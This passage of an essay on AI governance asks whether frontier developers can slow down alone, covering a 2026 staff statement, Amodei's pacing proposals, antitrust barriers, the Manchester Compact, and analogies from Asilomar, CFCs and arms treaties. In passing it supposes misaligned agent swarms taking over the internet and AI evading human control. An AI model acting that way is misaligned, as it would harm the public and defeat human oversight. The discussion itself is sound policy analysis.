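Real developers also make this choice many times. Suppose the two in the first game promise to slow only as long as the other does. A developer that breaks the promise gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Breaking it leaves the developer worse off on average if, after each round, the chance of another is more than one half. But each developer has to be able to see what the other did, and the threat to stop slowing may not deter anyone if one round might decide the race. Some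 people expect AI that builds its own successors to create that situation, because a small lead could grow quickly.

Developers can also slow down to different degrees. OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, without waiting for an agreement. So competition leaves developers some room to slow down alone, but these cases don't show that a developer could do so for a year.

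### What AI workers asked for in July 2026

The best-known statement of the problem by insiders is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves.

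*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the request by 28 July, its first day. The total rose to 1,171 the next day and had passed 1,200 by 30 July. Signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

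Stan points out that they asked only for the option to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet. In terms of the first game, they wanted someone to train the inspectors before anyone decided on a penalty.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), though its chief AI scientist had signed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

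The statement is good evidence that many people in these companies feel trapped by competition, but weaker evidence that they are trapped, because signing required little sacrifice. The signatures also don't all mean the same thing, since Amodei can slow Anthropic down and a junior engineer there can't. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment would be true whether the companies' leaders were unable to stop or just preferred not to.

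### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

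His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

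Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. The second and third depend on other people, which fits his view that he is in the second game. ABC News describes several levels of international agreement that he considers possible. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

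The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles, but to enforce a speed limit they would have to measure how much AI contributes to research. Google's October figures on human involvement were not enough to determine that even for one company.

Amodei argues that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk, though he was not calling for a halt. He thinks the pause demanded by the 2023 open letter made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But in an earlier essay, he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. If one chief executive can revise his view of the costs and benefits so much in a short time, the numbers in the game depend partly on beliefs, which evidence can change.

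In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He describes Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers.

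Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company can set an example of safety without being in the lead, as Amodei admits. The objection is serious because, if Anthropic's lead makes rivals hurry, the company is helping to create the pressure it gives as a reason for not slowing down alone.

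### What companies and governments have agreed

By early December, none of the main steps since July required a developer or a country to slow down.

| Step | Status | Does it limit the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Under way or agreed | No, but they could help to check a limit |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Not by its reported terms |
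| US–China hotline for AI incidents | The White House has taken steps to set it up | No |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal for 2027 | None of its four guardrails sets a limit |

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically, as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

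If that summary is fair, the first premise of the race argument fails for the US government. A president who wants the companies to press ahead has chosen the pace, at least for his own country, rather than being forced into one he dislikes. China's position is less clear. Veiga reports that Xi Jinping warned in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control, but a leader can want both control and speed.

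The evaluators could serve as the inspectors in the game, but Dave Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they have no government penalties to enforce their findings, as bank examiners do. Evaluators might be enough by themselves in the second game, because a company would slow down if it knew its rivals were slowing. In the first game, they would only let everyone know which companies were racing.

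### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

In most industries, competitors who agree to produce less are breaking the law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification. An agreement among AI companies to pause development might look like one of these, because direct competitors would be deciding together when to release products.

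AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is that established companies would use an agreement to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. An agreement to slow down could also keep prices up, and the companies that benefited would be the ones reporting how dangerous their products were.

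Even talking about a slowdown carries a legal risk. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had unlawfully agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements. In the second game, developers slow down only if they can reassure each other, but a chief executive who says "we will slow down if you do" may be giving a plaintiff evidence, however a court rules on this complaint.

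Antitrust law doesn't excuse every failure to slow down, though. A company can delay its own model without consulting anyone, and Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption before it works on safety. A government could also impose the same limit on every developer, so that they wouldn't need an agreement among themselves. If officials rather than the companies set the limit, that would also address the suspicion that the companies want limits in order to shut out competitors.

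### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to get such rules from governments. In September he said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an agreement on AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave it a name, the Manchester Compact, and four guardrails. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are as follows:

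- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is close to a definition of control, and the second and third would make developers easier to observe. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but none of the four guardrails directly limits how fast developers may go. The first could still slow a developer down if governments took it literally and forbade models that failed it. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits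 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A developer required to supply such proof before building a more powerful system would have to wait until the proof existed.

Britain is also waiting for others, and will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That is sensible if a British law would only send laboratories abroad. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could regulate at least one frontier developer's work there without any other country's permission. If every country waits like this, governments will be in the same position as the companies, each waiting for the others to act.

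### The charge that race talk hides decisions

Critics of the race argument say that it makes business decisions seem beyond anyone's control. Garzón finds it odd that the people who warn that AI may endanger humanity also have the greatest financial incentive to keep developing it. They have given these warnings for years, while their companies have risen in value. He thinks the story of Frankenstein's monster distracts people from the doctor, and that the remedy is to limit the power of AI's owners. Applied to the race argument, his criticism is that calling the race unstoppable hides decisions by identifiable people who profit from them.

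The record gives this charge a good deal of support. OpenAI's executives went ahead with tests that two employees had warned were poorly monitored, and no competitor made them do it. Anthropic's leaders signed the contracts that now make a long pause so expensive, which lowered their own payoff in the game for slowing down.

The same competition also leaves companies room to make different decisions. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale, and it went ahead. OpenAI, which faced much the same rivals, said it would put off its own share sale this year while it continued its safety work.

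Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations shape what companies find profitable. The American companies compete under rules that the government set and that Congress and the president could change. Calling the race unstoppable is convenient for both the companies and the politicians, because people who believe it won't expect politicians to intervene.

### Responsibility for a race nobody can end alone

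People can be responsible for a situation that none of them can end alone. Suppose ten boats fish in the same bay and the fish are running out. If one skipper stays in port, the other nine catch most of what he leaves, so he can't save the bay by himself. But he can report his catch honestly and support a quota. If he instead buys a bigger boat and campaigns against the quota, he is partly responsible for the situation he blames when he says he has no choice but to fish.

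The interview *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* raises the problem that if the leader of an AI laboratory quit to become a professor, the race would continue and the world would be no safer. That is a fair defence of his staying, but it doesn't cover what he does in the job, such as whether he tests models carefully or lobbies for rules that would bind both his company and its rivals.

Garzón's claim that a minority has always held control is therefore true only for some goals. Amodei can reliably get Anthropic to delay a model, but he can't slow the whole industry. Congress and the president together could probably slow the American companies. The race argument is strongest when applied to the American and Chinese companies together, because no person or group can yet reliably slow both.

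The race argument and the charge against it can both be right, because an executive who can't set the industry's pace can still be to blame for making it faster.

### Asilomar

People have held back promising or profitable technology before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although they were competing for discoveries and prizes. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines the following year.

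Asilomar is evidence that competitors can sometimes stop themselves. The pause held even though Berg's group had no power to punish anyone, as it can in the second game. But it lasted only months for most experiments, and the scientists were mostly academics who knew each other and depended on public grants, which an agency could withdraw if a laboratory ignored the guidelines. Hardly any industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in 1976. AI developers owe their investors and suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and a pause of a few months may not give researchers enough time to solve alignment.

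### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is closer to the first game with a penalty. Chemical companies made good money from CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A country that gave them up alone would bear the cost while others kept selling them. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, and later versions banned the gases altogether. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing customers and supplies. Poorer countries got more time and, later, money to help them switch, and every country eventually joined.

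The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, so one country restricted its own industry alone when the cost was bearable. This supports critics who say that competition is a weaker excuse than governments claim.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Chemical manufacturers could develop and sell substitutes, whereas a developer that gives up its most capable model has nothing equally good to offer. A chemical company that stopped a year early also did not risk falling permanently behind, as an AI developer might. Cheating was also detectable in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. Inspectors could not detect a secret training run this way. They might track the supply of advanced chips instead, but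 they would learn more about who has the computers than about what the computers are doing.

### Germ weapons

Restraint has also failed for lack of inspections. President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Three years later, both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

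The United States lost little by stopping, while Soviet leaders thought a hidden arsenal was worth having and faced little risk of anyone proving it existed. An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same way if it relied on promises. The temptation to cheat might be greater, since a secret lead in AI would bring commercial as well as military advantages.

Fortune (2026) reports that some experts therefore want a deal like the nuclear arms treaties, with verification and limits on both sides. Such a deal can work for a long time between rivals who distrust each other. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases while the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. When Anthropic first called for a way to pause AI, in June, it cited agreements on this class of missile as a loose model, according to Scientific American. But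 the treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. A deal on AI would also be harder to verify, because a copy of a model's weights is much harder to find than a missile.
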